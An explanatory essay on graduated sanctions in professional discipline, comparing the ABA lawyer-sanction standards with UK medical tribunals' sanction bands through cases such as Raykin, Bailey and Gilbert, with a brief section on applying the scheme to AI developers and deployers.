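# Graduated Sanctions for Harmful AI Deployment: Lessons from Professional Discipline

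## What are graduated sanctions, and what do they weigh?

Graduated sanctions are penalties ordered by severity. A regulator chooses among them based on the seriousness of a breach and the conduct of the person or firm responsible. Regulators of lawyers, doctors and engineers use them, and some AI laws now contain versions of them.

Lawyers must keep their clients' money safe and separate from their firm's own, but two lawyers who break this rule can face very different sanctions. One might pay an office bill from the clients' account because she clicked on the wrong line, then notice the same afternoon, put the money back and call the client. Another, short of cash for months, might take the same sum on purpose and make up an account statement to hide it. Under the American Bar Association's standards for imposing sanctions, which the Michigan Supreme Court adopted in 2000, the careless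 lawyer can expect an admonition, which is a private rebuke, if the client suffered little or no harm. The thief can expect to lose the right to practise. If he also shows the false statement to the disciplinary board, that deception is a separate reason for a heavier penalty.

### The sanction ladder

A sanction ladder is an ordered list of penalties. The penalties have different names in different professions, but much the same effects. The table compares the ladder for American lawyers with the one the General Medical Council applies to doctors in the United Kingdom.

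| Rung | What it does | US lawyers | UK doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells the practitioner that the conduct was wrong; leaves the right to practise untouched | Admonition (private) | Advice or warning |
| Reprimand | Declares the same thing in public | Reprimand, also called censure | No separate rung |
| Conditions on practice | Lets the practitioner carry on under supervision, retraining or limits on the work | Probation | Undertakings (which the doctor agrees to) or conditions (which a tribunal imposes, for up to three years) |
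| Suspension | Stops practice for a time | Generally six months or more | Up to 12 months in most cases |
| Loss of licence | Ends the right to practise | Disbarment | Erasure from the register |

Neither column includes fines, which are a common sanction elsewhere. English solicitors, for example, can be fined. Fines rank somewhere between a reprimand and a suspension, though a large fine may be harsher than a short suspension. Regulators can also attach orders that have no fixed place in the ranking. The American list includes repaying the client, sitting an ethics examination and attending courses.

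Graduated sanctions require a way to match the penalty to the case. The American standards for disciplining lawyers start from a presumptive sanction, the penalty that would apply before anyone considers special circumstances. It depends on the duty the lawyer violated, the lawyer's state of mind, and the actual or potential injury. Aggravating factors, such as earlier discipline, then increase the penalty, and mitigating factors, such as prompt repair, reduce it. Medical tribunals in Britain used to begin with the mildest option and move up only when it would not protect the public. *Sanctions overhaul for doctors* (Wiltshire and Anderson, 2025) explains that since 24 November 2025 tribunals have first judged how much risk the doctor poses and then looked up a range of sanctions for that kind of case. Some regulators also escalate sanctions over time against the same offender, on the theory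 that a mild response is enough for most people and heavier ones can be reserved for the rest.

Few cases end in the most severe sanctions. The General Medical Council's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026) reports that the register held 410,566 doctors in 2025. That year the regulator assessed 13,465 concerns and sent 997 of them on to a full investigation. Its case examiners, who decide what happens after an investigation, ruled on 679 cases. They closed 309 without action, gave advice in 16, issued 110 warnings, agreed undertakings with 60 doctors and sent 184 cases to a tribunal. The tribunals concluded 160 hearings, in which they suspended 68 doctors and struck off 48, or roughly one registered doctor in 8,500. They placed conditions on only seven doctors, because the milder cases had mostly ended earlier, by warning or agreement.

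### How discipline differs from punishment and from damages

If a surgeon operates drunk and injures a patient, a prosecutor can seek a criminal conviction and the patient can sue for damages. The medical regulator has the narrower task of deciding whether the surgeon should keep operating and, if so, on what terms.

The American Bar Association's *Rule 18* (2020), a model for state disciplinary procedure, classes lawyers' discipline in the United States as neither civil nor criminal. It requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than most civil suits require but a lower one than a criminal conviction requires.

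Professional discipline is separate from a claim for damages. In the conduct rules for lawyers that the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes, a breach does not by itself give anyone grounds to sue. Under the American Bar Association's standards, the sanction does not depend on whether the injured client complained, withdrew the complaint, or recommended a particular penalty. In Britain, the General Medical Council's *Deciding whether to refer a matter to the GMC (Doctors)* (2025) likewise states that the council's role is not to resolve individual complaints or punish doctors for past mistakes.

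That last disclaimer is common, and courts have backed it. In *Ziderman v General Dental Council* (Privy Council, 1976), Lord Diplock held that a dentist who faces discipline after a criminal conviction is not being punished a second time for the same offence. Discipline is meant to protect future patients and the standing of the profession. *The South Australian take on the purpose of disciplinary proceedings* (2006) reproduces a similar passage from a 2001 judgment by Chief Justice Doyle. On his account, a tribunal protects the public both by keeping unfit people out of practice and by making orders that hold everyone else to proper standards.

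English judges have been more open about the punitive side of sanctions. In the 2011 *Dennison* case, which the New Law Journal summarised, the High Court gave three purposes for sanctions on solicitors. Some orders punish the solicitor and deter others, although that is not their main purpose. Some remove the solicitor's opportunity to repeat the misconduct. The most fundamental purpose is to maintain public confidence in the profession. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, also accepts that its sanctions may be punitive but says punishment is not their primary purpose.

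Disciplinary sanctions can punish even when that is not their stated purpose. A doctor suspended for a year loses a year's income. But the stated purpose still affects outcomes, often to the practitioner's disadvantage. A criminal court may shorten a sentence because the offender has a good character and a family to support. These considerations count for less in a disciplinary hearing because they have little bearing on public safety or trust in the profession. The General Medical Council's *Sanctions guidance* (2024), which tribunals used until November 2025, put the reputation of the whole profession above the interests of any one doctor.

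The regulator can enforce these aims because it controls the licence. It can require a practitioner to work under supervision or make a return to work depend on proof of change, which a court awarding damages cannot do. Under the American standards, a disbarred lawyer must wait at least five years before applying for readmission, then pass the bar examination again and prove rehabilitation. The regulator can also act while it is still investigating. In 2025, according to the General Medical Council, interim tribunals considered 350 cases, suspending 55 doctors and putting conditions on 229 without deciding whether the allegations were true. A regulator that does not control a licence would normally have to ask a court for such an order.

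### Intent, inexperience, repair and apology

Discipline is mostly concerned with preventing future harm, but it still considers what practitioners were thinking at the time and whether they apologized. These facts bear on blame, which no scheme has managed to leave out, and help predict whether practitioners will repeat the conduct. The General Medical Council's *Decision making principles in fitness to practise (Doctors)* (2023, last updated March 2026) treats past harm as important but the risk of repetition as the key consideration when patients' safety is at stake. Four factors recur as evidence of blame, risk, or both.

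Intent comes first because it has the most influence on the sanction. The American Bar Association distinguishes three states of mind. A lawyer acts with intent when consciously trying to bring about a particular result, with knowledge when aware of what is going on but without that purpose, and with negligence when failing to heed a substantial risk that a reasonable lawyer would have heeded. The lawyer's state of mind helps to set the presumptive sanction, while the other three factors only adjust it afterwards. The usual reason is that a person who chose to do wrong is more to blame than one who slipped, and may well do it again. Careless people also repeat their mistakes, though, so intent is a weaker sign of future misconduct than it seems. The American standards allow for this, since a pattern of neglect that causes serious harm to a client can lead to disbarment without proof that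 the lawyer meant any of it.

Inexperience lightens a sanction because a beginner is considered less to blame and more able to learn. The American list of mitigating factors includes it, and substantial experience is listed as aggravating. The General Medical Council's 2024 guidance was more cautious. It allowed a tribunal to give weight to the stage a doctor had reached in a UK career, particularly where the doctor had since reflected on what to do differently, but this would have limited influence in cases of serious dishonesty or predatory behaviour. But the inexperience that reduces a surgeon's blame may also mean a higher risk to patients. Conditions such as supervision are a sensible response, since they address the risk without a heavier penalty.

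The word "remediation" covers two different activities. One is repairing the harm: giving the money back, treating the injury, correcting the record. The other is removing the cause, by retraining or by changing how the work gets done. The American standards emphasise repair, and give credit for a "timely good faith effort" to put things right. Medical regulators emphasise the cause, and can give a great deal of credit for removing it. Under the General Medical Council's current principles, a doctor who has successfully dealt with the risk is unlikely to face action solely to protect patients, even where a patient came to harm. (The regulator may still act if the case is grave enough to damage public trust.)

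Speed matters for both kinds. Early repair limits the damage and is better evidence of the practitioner's character, because someone who acts before anyone has complained is not doing it to prepare for a hearing. In the American scheme, compelled repayment does not count as mitigation. The 2024 medical guidance treated remedial steps taken only when prompted, just before the hearing, as a sign that the doctor lacked insight, the profession's term for understanding what went wrong and why it matters.

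An apology counts as a sign of reform. It does little to reduce the harm, though it may matter a good deal to the person harmed. American disciplinary boards can treat remorse as mitigating and a refusal to acknowledge wrongdoing as aggravating. For doctors, an early apology is evidence of insight. In 2024, the General Medical Council tried to remove doctors' reasons for withholding one. Tribunals would not treat an apology by itself as an admission of guilt, and if a doctor's employer had prevented the apology, that would count in the doctor's favour. The paper introducing the Council's *Sanctions Guidance for MPTS fitness to practise panels and GMC decision makers* records that in 2015 the regulator dropped a plan to let its panels order doctors to apologise. That was probably wise, because an apology made under orders is poor evidence of insight.

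Apology is still the easiest of the four to fake. People whose livelihoods depend on seeming sorry have a strong incentive to feign remorse, and some people who are sorry express it badly. According to the 2024 guidance for tribunals, culture, illness and speaking in a second language can all affect how a doctor expresses regret. Repair is easier to verify because a tribunal can check whether and when the money was returned, so prompt repair is the more reliable signal when the two conflict.

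### Developers and deployers

Anyone applying this scheme to AI has to decide whom it covers. A developer builds an AI model or system and puts it on the market; the European Union's AI Act calls this party the "provider". A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or services. The company that sells software for reading X-rays is a developer, and the hospital that runs the software on its patients is a deployer. One firm can be both, as when a company builds a chatbot and uses it to answer its own customers.

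The division affects all four factors, because the two parties know different things and can repair different things. A developer can retrain the model or withdraw it everywhere. A deployer can usually only change how its own staff use the system or switch it off, but it often sees the harm first and knows the person who suffered it.

A few deployers, such as a doctor using a diagnostic tool or a lawyer using a chatbot to draft a brief, already answer to a professional regulator. But most developers and deployers are companies, which have no single mind to examine for intent or remorse. Most of these companies also hold no licence that a regulator could suspend.

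## How do lawyer regulators choose a sanction?

Most American states draw on the American Bar Association's Standards for Imposing Lawyer Sanctions when choosing a penalty. The association itself cannot take away a lawyer's licence. Typically, a panel hears the case and recommends a sanction, and the state's highest court makes the final decision.

The Standards were a response to complaints that lawyer discipline was inconsistent. In 1970 a committee of the association under Tom Clark, a former Supreme Court justice, called American lawyer discipline "scandalous". It also found that earlier cases were often no guide to the penalty a lawyer would get. Levin (1998), in *The Emperor's Clothes and Other Tales About the Standards*, recounts this history and criticises the Standards in detail. The association published them in 1986, after a second committee had read every reported decision in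 which an American court publicly disciplined a lawyer over about four years in the early 1980s. Long (2023), in *Imposing Lawyer Sanctions in a Post-January 6 World*, explains that the committee recorded the offence, the sanction and the court's reasons in each case, then looked for patterns. The Standards are therefore partly advice based on what courts were already doing.

They are only advice unless a state makes them binding. Long finds that a clear majority of states use them in some form. North Dakota, for instance, wrote the basic test into its court rules. North Dakota Courts' *3.0 Generally* (2001) lists the same four considerations in the same order.

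### The four questions

A court first asks which duty the lawyer violated. Lawyers have duties to clients, the public, the legal system and their profession, and each group of duties has its own presumptive sanctions. Neglecting a client, for example, falls in a different group from lying to a judge.

Regulators next consider the lawyer's state of mind. Under the American Bar Association's definitions, intent requires a "conscious objective or purpose", knowledge requires only "conscious awareness", and negligence is a failure "to heed a substantial risk". Suppose three lawyers miss a hearing. One stays away because he wants his client to lose, which is intent. Another remembers the hearing but plays golf instead, which is knowledge. The third wrote down the wrong date, which is negligence.

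The court then looks at the injury, on a scale from "little or no" to "serious". It can also count potential injury, meaning harm that was reasonably foreseeable and would probably have followed if something had not intervened.

These three answers produce the presumptive sanction, and the aggravating and mitigating factors come last.

### A worked example: the neglected claim

Take a lawyer who agrees to file a claim for an injured client and fails to do it on time. The rules on lack of diligence give these presumptive sanctions, where "injury" includes potential injury:

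| State of mind | Little or no injury | Injury | Serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | Admonition | Reprimand | Reprimand |
| Knowing | No entry | Suspension | Disbarment |

A lawyer who puts the wrong date in her diary and so loses a client's $20,000 claim can expect a reprimand. If the same mistake only makes the client wait an extra three weeks, with no deadline at stake, the sanction is an admonition. If she misses a deadline but the judge accepts the claim late, the client loses nothing. The presumptive sanction is still a reprimand, because the loss was foreseeable and would probably have happened without the judge's help.

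A lawyer's state of mind can make the sanction much more severe. Suppose a lawyer knows about a client's deadline but lets it pass to finish a better-paying case. She acts with knowledge but not intent, because she does not want her client to lose, and this points to suspension. If the money at stake was meant to pay for the client's lifelong nursing care, a court could call the injury serious, and the starting point would then be disbarment.

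The table has no entry for a lawyer who knowingly ignores a client's case but, by luck, does almost no harm. Levin points out that the drafters assumed less deliberate misconduct would cause less injury. When that assumption fails, a court has to choose between rules that do not fit, and it can justify very different sanctions.

### Applying the factors

The American Bar Association lists eleven aggravating factors and thirteen mitigating ones. Several on one list are nearly the opposite of factors on the other, including those that cover motive, experience, repairing the harm and apology.

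| Subject | Counts for the lawyer | Counts against the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | No dishonest or selfish motive | Dishonest or selfish motive |
| Experience | Inexperience in practice | Substantial experience in practice |
| Repair | Timely good-faith effort to repay the client or put things right | Indifference to repaying the client |
| Remorse | Remorse | Refusal to admit that the conduct was wrong |
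| Candour | Full and free disclosure to the disciplinary board, or a cooperative attitude | Obstruction, false evidence or other deception during the case |

Repair is the only factor in the table that must be "timely" to earn credit, so late remorse can still count. Resigning before the case ends counts neither for nor against a lawyer, so it cannot earn leniency. The same is true of compelled repayment.

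The lawyer with the wrong date in her diary, whose client lost $20,000, is in her first year of practice. She told the client the same day, repaid the money herself within a month, and answered all the board's questions. These factors all count in her favour, but there is little room to reduce her sanction. The only sanction lighter than a reprimand is a private admonition, and the Standards reserve private discipline for minor misconduct with little or no injury. A strict court would keep the reprimand, though a lenient one might find that her quick repayment had made the injury small. The lawyer who knowingly missed the Friday deadline would benefit more from the same behaviour, because a court could reduce her suspension to a public reprimand, perhaps with probation.

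Suppose the careless lawyer has practiced for 25 years and was reprimanded for the same thing two years ago. Under the separate rules for earlier discipline, the presumptive sanction rises to suspension when a lawyer who has already been reprimanded repeats similar misconduct and causes injury. An admonition is generally ruled out for any repeat offender. If this lawyer also blames the client and refuses to pay, the court has further reasons to increase the sanction.

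### Disagreement over inexperience

States disagree about when a lawyer's inexperience should reduce the sanction. In the decisions Levin collected, courts in Minnesota and New Jersey refused to reduce the penalty for taking clients' money, reasoning that even the newest lawyer knows this is wrong. Courts in Florida and Louisiana counted inexperience in favour of lawyers who had taken clients' money, and the Louisiana lawyer had also lied about receiving the funds.

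Courts also differ on who is inexperienced, since the Standards set no number of years. Colorado's highest court described a lawyer with six to eight years in practice as inexperienced, but in another case found six years to be substantial experience.

The rules themselves vary too. Zavieh, in *Attorney Discipline*, compares two neighbouring states from the point of view of a lawyer who defends other lawyers in disciplinary cases. Nevada lists inexperience as mitigating and substantial experience as aggravating. California has no aggravating factor for time in practice. Instead it gives credit for many years without discipline, provided that the misconduct is not especially serious. A lawyer with 25 clean years could therefore find that the same career hurts her in one state and helps her in the other. (In Nevada she could still ask for credit for the clean record, if the panel gives it the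 same weight.)

Zavieh argues that if discipline exists to protect the public, time in practice should not matter, because a veteran who makes a mistake is no more dangerous than a beginner who makes the same one. She would still give beginners some leniency out of fairness, but does not think fairness justifies punishing veterans more. Levin is sceptical of both leniency for beginners and harsher sanctions for veterans. In 1998 she argued that older lawyers might know the ethics rules less well because law schools had only recently begun to require courses in them, but this argument is weaker now that veterans have taken those courses. Her better argument is that much misconduct comes from depression, drinking or overwork, which experience does not cure. In a study she cites of lawyers in Washington State, 18% of those with two to 20 years in practice were problem drinkers, compared with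 25% of those with more than 20.

Levin would let inexperience reduce a sanction only when it caused the misconduct. For example, she suggests supervised probation instead of suspension for a young lawyer working alone who takes on too many clients and does not know how to cope. This test seems right because it ties the lighter sanction to a problem that supervision can fix. Colorado's court, which had no such test, disbarred an inexperienced lawyer in roughly this position in 1994. A year later it gave another a 30-day suspension for a pattern of neglect that it blamed partly on inexperience.

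### Two recent decisions

The Colorado Supreme Court's *In the Matter of Attorney-Respondent Igor Raykin* (2025) shows how much mitigating factors can change a sanction. In May 2022 Raykin attended an online meeting about the schooling of a child he represented. In front of the child and the parents, he swore repeatedly at school staff and told one of them that she belonged in the gutter. The next day he sent an email calling her "a cancer to kids". When the regulator first asked for an explanation, he defended the email.

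A hearing board found that Raykin had used means with no real purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden other people. It decided that he had knowingly violated a professional duty, and took suspension as its starting point. In mitigation, Raykin had started seeing an anger management specialist, had admitted being a bully, and had written to the staff to apologise, though not until February 2024, some 21 months after the meeting. The board was impressed by his "genuine contrition" and found that the mitigating evidence far outweighed the single aggravating factor. It ordered a public censure and a medical examination at his own expense.

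Raykin appealed, arguing in part that the Standards' list of professional duties does not include politeness to third parties. The list does omit it, but the Colorado Supreme Court affirmed the sanction in March 2025, holding that the Standards are a starting point and do not override the state's own conduct rules.

*Lawyer Disciplinary Board v. Brian W. Bailey* (2026), decided by West Virginia's highest court, the Supreme Court of Appeals, concerns a lawyer who had practised since 2005. He worked alone and left an assistant to run most of the office. Five clients complained. One lost her lawsuit after Bailey failed to answer the other side's requests for evidence, and she learned of the dismissal more than a month later. Another, who has difficulty reading, overpaid by $2,250 and could not get a refund. Bailey also paid clients' money into his office account instead of a separate trust account.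 A disciplinary panel counted 41 violations.

The court went through the four questions in order. Bailey had breached duties of all four kinds. He said he had only been negligent, but the court inferred that he had acted knowingly from the length and consistency of the pattern. It found direct and serious harm to four clients. It then accepted seven aggravating factors, including long experience and lack of remorse, and no mitigating ones. The panel had excluded Bailey's mitigating evidence after he failed to hand over documents, and he had not objected in time.

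In June 2026 the court suspended Bailey for two years, although the panel had recommended disbarment. Under the American Bar Association's rules, disbarment is the starting point for knowing neglect that causes serious injury, even before any aggravating factors are considered. The court also ordered Bailey to refund the $2,250, take 12 hours of classes and pay the costs. It reasoned mainly from its own past cases, including one in which a lawyer with 36 similar violations received an 18-month suspension. It also distinguished mishandling clients' money, which Bailey had done, from misappropriating it, which normally leads to disbarment in West Virginia. The court repeated an earlier remark that there is no "magic formula" for weighing the factors.

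Raykin's apology reduced his sanction from suspension to censure. Bailey also received less than the presumptive sanction, although he had no mitigating factors. The two courts asked much the same four questions, but the West Virginia court relied mostly on precedent.

### Do the Standards make sanctions consistent?

Levin's main complaint is that courts can disagree before they reach the aggravating and mitigating factors, partly because misconduct is hard to sort into categories. Disbarment is the presumptive sanction for knowingly converting a client's property, and suspension for dealing with it improperly, but the Standards do not define conversion. Colorado's court once suspended a lawyer for what many people would call conversion. He had mixed $9,400 of a client's money with his own, spent funds on other things, and ignored requests to return the money until six months after the client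 had gone to the regulator. Long adds that some duties are classified oddly. For example, charging an unreasonable fee counts as a breach of duty to the profession, although the client pays the fee.

"Injury" is defined just as loosely. The definition covers harm to a client but doesn't specify whether worry or frustration counts. This matters in neglect cases, where distress may be all the client suffered, because "little or no" injury leads to a private admonition. In 1997 Oregon's highest court treated a client's anxiety as actual injury when a lawyer would not return original documents. The same year, it found no actual injury to a client who could not reach his lawyer at all about a criminal appeal. West Virginia now accepts delay and understandable frustration as actual injury, which is the better view because clients hire lawyers partly to avoid both.

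The factors have no assigned weights. According to Levin, the academic who worked with the drafting committee later explained that it had meant mitigating factors to matter less than state of mind and injury, but the text does not include this. Courts mostly list the factors they find and announce a result. Character evidence can be especially distorting, because good character reduces a sanction while bad character does not increase it, and well-connected lawyers can more easily get support from prominent people. In a 1987 Washington case, a lawyer with five earlier sanctions submitted 22 affidavits from judges, lawyers and clients. He received a two-year suspension, although the disciplinary board had recommended disbarment.

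The resulting sanctions are uneven. Colorado's court publicly censured one lawyer in 1995 for neglecting two client matters, and in 1997 suspended another for a year for neglect and incompetence involving two clients. Levin cautions that no two cases have identical facts, so a real difference between them may explain the different sanctions. Suspension length is still an obvious source of variation, because the recommended range runs from six months to three years, with no advice on choosing within it.

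Courts also use the Standards unevenly. Long found that some courts apply every step, while Maryland's court mostly borrows the lists of factors and Mississippi's had not cited the Standards since 1999. Part of the problem is that the Standards are old. The drafters worked mainly from cases decided under an earlier code of conduct, and nobody has amended the text since email was new, though courts now have to choose sanctions for lawyers who file citations made up by AI.

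Both critics still defend the method. Levin calls the Standards "a useful step" and thinks the worst inconsistency occurs in states with no standards. Long sees nothing inherently wrong with the four questions and considers them the drafters' most lasting contribution. The best argument for the questions is that they require a court to give its reasons in a fixed order, so readers can see which step decided the outcome. A reader who thinks Bailey's sanction was too light can see that the court agreed with the panel on duty, knowledge, injury and aggravation, and disagreed only about the comparison with earlier cases. The argument is weaker for the final step, where a court can list seven factors without explaining how much weight it gave any of them.

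Levin would go further and adopt binding standards that are clearer and more complete, though she admits that nobody has found an easy way to combine consistency with flexibility. California had already tried something like this by 1998. Its rules required disbarment for certain offences regardless of mitigating circumstances such as inexperience, repayment or remorse.

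## How do medical regulators choose a sanction?

American courts that discipline lawyers begin with the breach and ask what sanction fits it. Tribunals that discipline doctors in the United Kingdom must also ask whether the doctor is still a risk. If the doctor is no longer a risk, the tribunal may impose no sanction, even for serious misconduct.

The General Medical Council (GMC) investigates doctors and brings serious cases to hearings run by the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, whose tribunals make their decisions independently of the GMC.

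### The three stages of a hearing

The tribunal first decides which of the GMC's allegations are more likely than not to be true, then whether the doctor's fitness to practise is "impaired". Impairment requires a current and ongoing risk to patients' safety, public confidence in the profession or professional standards (GMC, 2025). To judge that risk, the tribunal considers how serious the proven facts are, the circumstances in which the doctor was working, and how the doctor has responded to the allegations.

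The tribunal moves to the third stage, sanction, only if it finds that the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired. It can then take no action or choose a sanction, from undertakings up to erasure, though it cannot erase a doctor whose only problem is ill health. If it finds no impairment, the most it can do is issue a warning.

The second stage can therefore matter more than the third. Chambers' *GMC v Anjum*, a case article written by the doctor's own lawyers, describes a consultant anaesthetist who admitted leaving an anaesthetised patient to go to the bathroom and engaging in sexual activity while he was away. The tribunal found serious misconduct but no impairment, and gave him a warning. The GMC appealed, arguing that the tribunal had given too much weight to his insight and remediation. The High Court dismissed the appeal.

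### Insight, repair and experience before November 2025

Until November 2025, tribunals considered sanctions in order of severity, starting with the mildest. Under the General Medical Council's 2024 guidance, they had to impose the first one that would protect the public, however hard it was on the doctor.

A doctor's insight had the most influence on how severe a sanction regulators chose. Under the guidance, doctors were likely to have insight if they accepted that they should have behaved differently, took timely steps to put things right and apologised before the hearing. Their insight could also develop during the case.

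Remediation, such as coaching, mentoring, training or rehabilitation, could end a case before the sanction stage. Under the guidance, fully successful remediation would make impairment unlikely. But some failings were hard to remedy, such as those of doctors who knew they were harming patients and did not stop. All mitigating factors counted for less when the concern was patient safety.

Inexperience mattered mostly when a doctor had since reflected on the mistake and shown insight into it. The guidance also noted that even a short suspension can disrupt the career of a doctor in training.

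The guidance listed ten factors that could point to erasure, the most severe sanction. These included abuse of position and serious harm to others. Like the American lists for lawyers, the guidance assigned the factors no weights.

### How the sanction bands work

The guidance in force since 24 November 2025 keeps the three stages but replaces the climb up the ladder with sanction bands. A band is the range of outcomes a tribunal should expect for one type of case at one level of risk. Wiltshire and Anderson list eight case types: sexual misconduct, dishonesty, violent or abusive behaviour, discrimination, clinical concerns, ill health, poor English, and convictions or findings by other authorities. The tribunal rates the risk to the public as lower, medium or higher, then looks up the band. For sexual misconduct, the bands are:

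| Risk to the public | Expected sanction |
|---|---|
| Lower | Suspension for up to 6 months |
| Medium | Suspension for 6 to 12 months |
| Higher | Suspension for 12 months, up to erasure |

Suppose a consultant makes sexual remarks to a nurse at a hospital party. He apologises the next day, admits everything to his employer and takes a course on professional boundaries. If a tribunal found his fitness to practise impaired at all, it might well rate the risk as lower, and he could expect a suspension of six months or less.

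The case is more serious if he made the remarks over a year to a trainee he supervised. Pulse's *MPTS introduces new 'banding' system for fitness-to-practise sanctions* lists persistent behaviour and abuse of a professional position among the features that make an allegation more serious. The tribunal could now rate the risk as medium, which means a sanction of six to twelve months.

Suppose he also groped the trainee and told her to delete his messages. According to BBC's *New guidance on doctors' sexual misconduct cases*, sexual assault will usually fall at the higher end of the spectrum, and an attempt to hide the behaviour also makes it more serious. The band would then contain only two outcomes, erasure or a 12-month suspension, which is the longest a tribunal can impose for misconduct.

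Before choosing a sanction, the tribunal must consider the options immediately above and below the one it favours. According to the GMC's account of the guidance, erasure may be proportionate when a doctor has shown a persistent lack of insight, or when staying on the register would undermine public confidence. The consultant is therefore more likely to lose his registration if he still maintains that the trainee misread a joke.

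Tribunals can go outside a band if they explain why. Character references should seldom be enough to justify this, because the guidance gives them limited weight against the need to protect the public. This makes it harder for well-connected doctors to gain an advantage. Such advantages were among Levin's complaints about American lawyers' cases.

The bands for dishonesty are lower. Gillespie and Rich (2025), both barristers, report that lower-risk dishonesty leads to a suspension of up to three months. The range for medium risk is three to nine months (Johnston, 2025, *Doctors face new rules as the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service Sanctions Guidance*). Rich points out that tribunals cannot reprimand or warn an impaired doctor, and that conditions may not suit a dishonest one. He hopes tribunals will read "up to" as allowing a suspension of about a month. American courts can publicly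 reprimand a lawyer in this position.

The guidance also avoids the language of blame. The GMC deliberately left the terms "aggravating" and "mitigating" out of the guidance on impairment, and it dislikes "culpability" because the word suggests wrongdoing rather than risk. In practice much of the old method survives, since the GMC accepts that factors that raise or lower risk are "akin to" aggravating and mitigating ones. A bigger difference from the American standards for lawyers is that tribunals must give more weight to the risk a doctor created than to what happened to one patient, because a small lapse can cause fatal harm while a gross one may do none.

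### Why the guidance changed

The new bands were partly a response to complaints that tribunals were inconsistent, above all in cases of sexual misconduct. The Royal College of Surgeons of England, which trains surgeons and sets standards for them, led much of the criticism. RCS England (2025) summarises a study in its *Bulletin* that covered 222 new tribunal cases heard between August 2023 and August 2024. Of these, 55 involved sexual misconduct, and tribunals found the doctor's fitness to practise impaired in 46. The tribunal imposed the sanction the GMC had proposed in 35 of those 46 cases. In the other 11 (23.9%), the GMC had proposed erasure but the tribunal only suspended the doctor.

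The study also criticised a lack of training for tribunal members. BBC's *Doctor sexual misconduct hearings too lenient, review suggests* describes a more recent case of a doctor who had a sexual relationship with a vulnerable patient, having exchanged messages with the patient since the patient was 13. The panel suspended the doctor for 12 months, citing evidence of insight, remediation and remorse.

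The 23.9% figure does not prove that tribunals were too lenient, because the GMC argues one side of the case and its proposal is not a neutral measure of the right sanction. When the GMC asks for erasure, a tribunal that disagrees can only be more lenient. The study is better evidence of a dispute over how far remediation should reduce the sanction for sexual misconduct. It also came too late to have started the reform, since the GMC consulted on new principles in March 2024 and the study appeared in September 2025, the month the tribunal service published its guidance.

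The bands would not have settled all 11 cases either, because even the highest one allows a suspension. But unless there are special reasons, they rule out a short suspension for a doctor whom the tribunal rates as high risk.

Johnston, who defends doctors in disciplinary cases, reports concern that tribunals could default to the bands without weighing the circumstances. In Pulse, Sara Foster of the Medical and Dental Defence Union of Scotland welcomed the change but warned that it should not become "a straitjacket". Rich had supported the draft, while Gillespie thought it unsuited to healthcare. By December 2025, Gillespie called the final version a real improvement, but Rich had grown worried about its complexity and only narrowly backed it. Both expected more appeals.

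### How far does guidance bind a tribunal?

The Court of Appeal considered this question in *GMC v Gilbert*, decided on 6 February 2026. According to *Sanctions Guidance is not a score sheet* (2026), an account of the judgment by the law firm Kingsley Napley, the allegations against James Gilbert, a consultant surgeon in Oxford, covered 2009 to 2022. They included sexually motivated comments to junior female colleagues, unwanted physical contact with them, and racist remarks in clinical settings, sometimes in front of patients.

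In August 2024 a tribunal found most of the allegations proved. It decided that his conduct was serious but remediable, noted that he had taken significant steps to change, and suspended him for eight months. The GMC appealed, joined by the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the health and care regulators. In April 2025 the High Court found two more allegations of racist comments proved and increased the suspension to 12 months, but refused to erase him from the medical register.

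The GMC appealed again, arguing that erasure was necessary because seven of the ten factors pointing to it were now present. Lord Justice Bean rejected this, holding that the overall gravity of the conduct mattered and that the list was not "a form of score sheet". One problem with counting factors is that a single act can match several. A sexual remark to a trainee during an operation could count as sexual misconduct, abuse of a senior position and conduct that damages the profession's reputation.

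The Authority argued that the High Court had not properly considered how difficult sexual and racist misconduct is to remediate. Lady Justice Andrews thought this assumed that "a leopard cannot change its spots". The Court of Appeal held that tribunals must assess remediation on the evidence, even in such cases, and dismissed all the appeals.

RCS England (2026) replied that the staff whom Gilbert had targeted would feel disappointed, and that the repeated appeals had added to their anguish.

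*Gilbert* concerned the old guidance, but its reasoning applies to the new one too. Tribunals no longer need to count factors for erasure, but they could still count the features that make an allegation serious when choosing a risk level. Pulse lists eleven such features, several of which overlap. The judgment does not give tribunals complete freedom, because a court hearing a GMC appeal asks whether the sanction was sufficient to protect the public. The court is especially cautious when the tribunal and the High Court have already agreed, so the decision shows only that Gilbert's suspension was within the range a tribunal could reasonably choose, not that it was the best choice.

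Five months later, a High Court case showed how tribunals must still use the guidance. *General Medical Council v Dr Manish Tripathi* (Richards, 2026) concerned a GP who had carried out a sexually motivated examination of a patient. The tribunal had suspended him for ten months, but it had quoted an outdated version of the guidance, in which the test was whether misconduct was "fundamentally incompatible" with registration. The test in the new version was whether the misconduct was difficult to remediate. The tribunal had also left serious harm out of its list of factors, considering how likely he was to repeat the misconduct but not how serious a repetition would be.

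Richards agreed that guidance is not binding in the way a statute is, but held that the tribunal had applied the wrong test. He quashed the suspension and sent the case to a new panel. The GMC had asked him to order the doctor's erasure, citing a 2025 case in which another judge had done so for a similar one-off sexual assault on a patient. He declined because he could not say that erasure was the only reasonable outcome.

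Together, the two judgments let tribunals reach their own conclusion if they address the right questions and explain their answers. Some explanations are still inadequate. The Professional Standards Authority's *Learning points Bulletin* (2026) covers decisions by the ten health and care regulators between April and September 2026. The Authority received 1,055 decisions and sent back 143 comments, 43 of them about insufficient reasons.

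### Can a tribunal recognise insight?

Insight influences every stage after the findings of fact. The Medical Defence Union, which supports doctors facing complaints, advises members in *Fitness to practise (FTP) procedures* that showing insight, apologising when appropriate and fixing the problem can significantly improve the outcome. The lawyers in *Anjum* say that unrepresented doctors can rarely demonstrate the appropriate insight and remediation, and recommend appointing specialist lawyers as soon as a hospital opens a serious investigation.

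Coaching may make someone a better doctor, for example when a lawyer sends them on a course. But a tribunal cannot easily tell from a polished reflective statement whether the doctor's understanding has changed or only the writing has. Doctors with good advice are also likely to look more insightful than equally sorry doctors without it. Records of training and supervision over many months are more useful than a statement because they are harder to produce just before a hearing.

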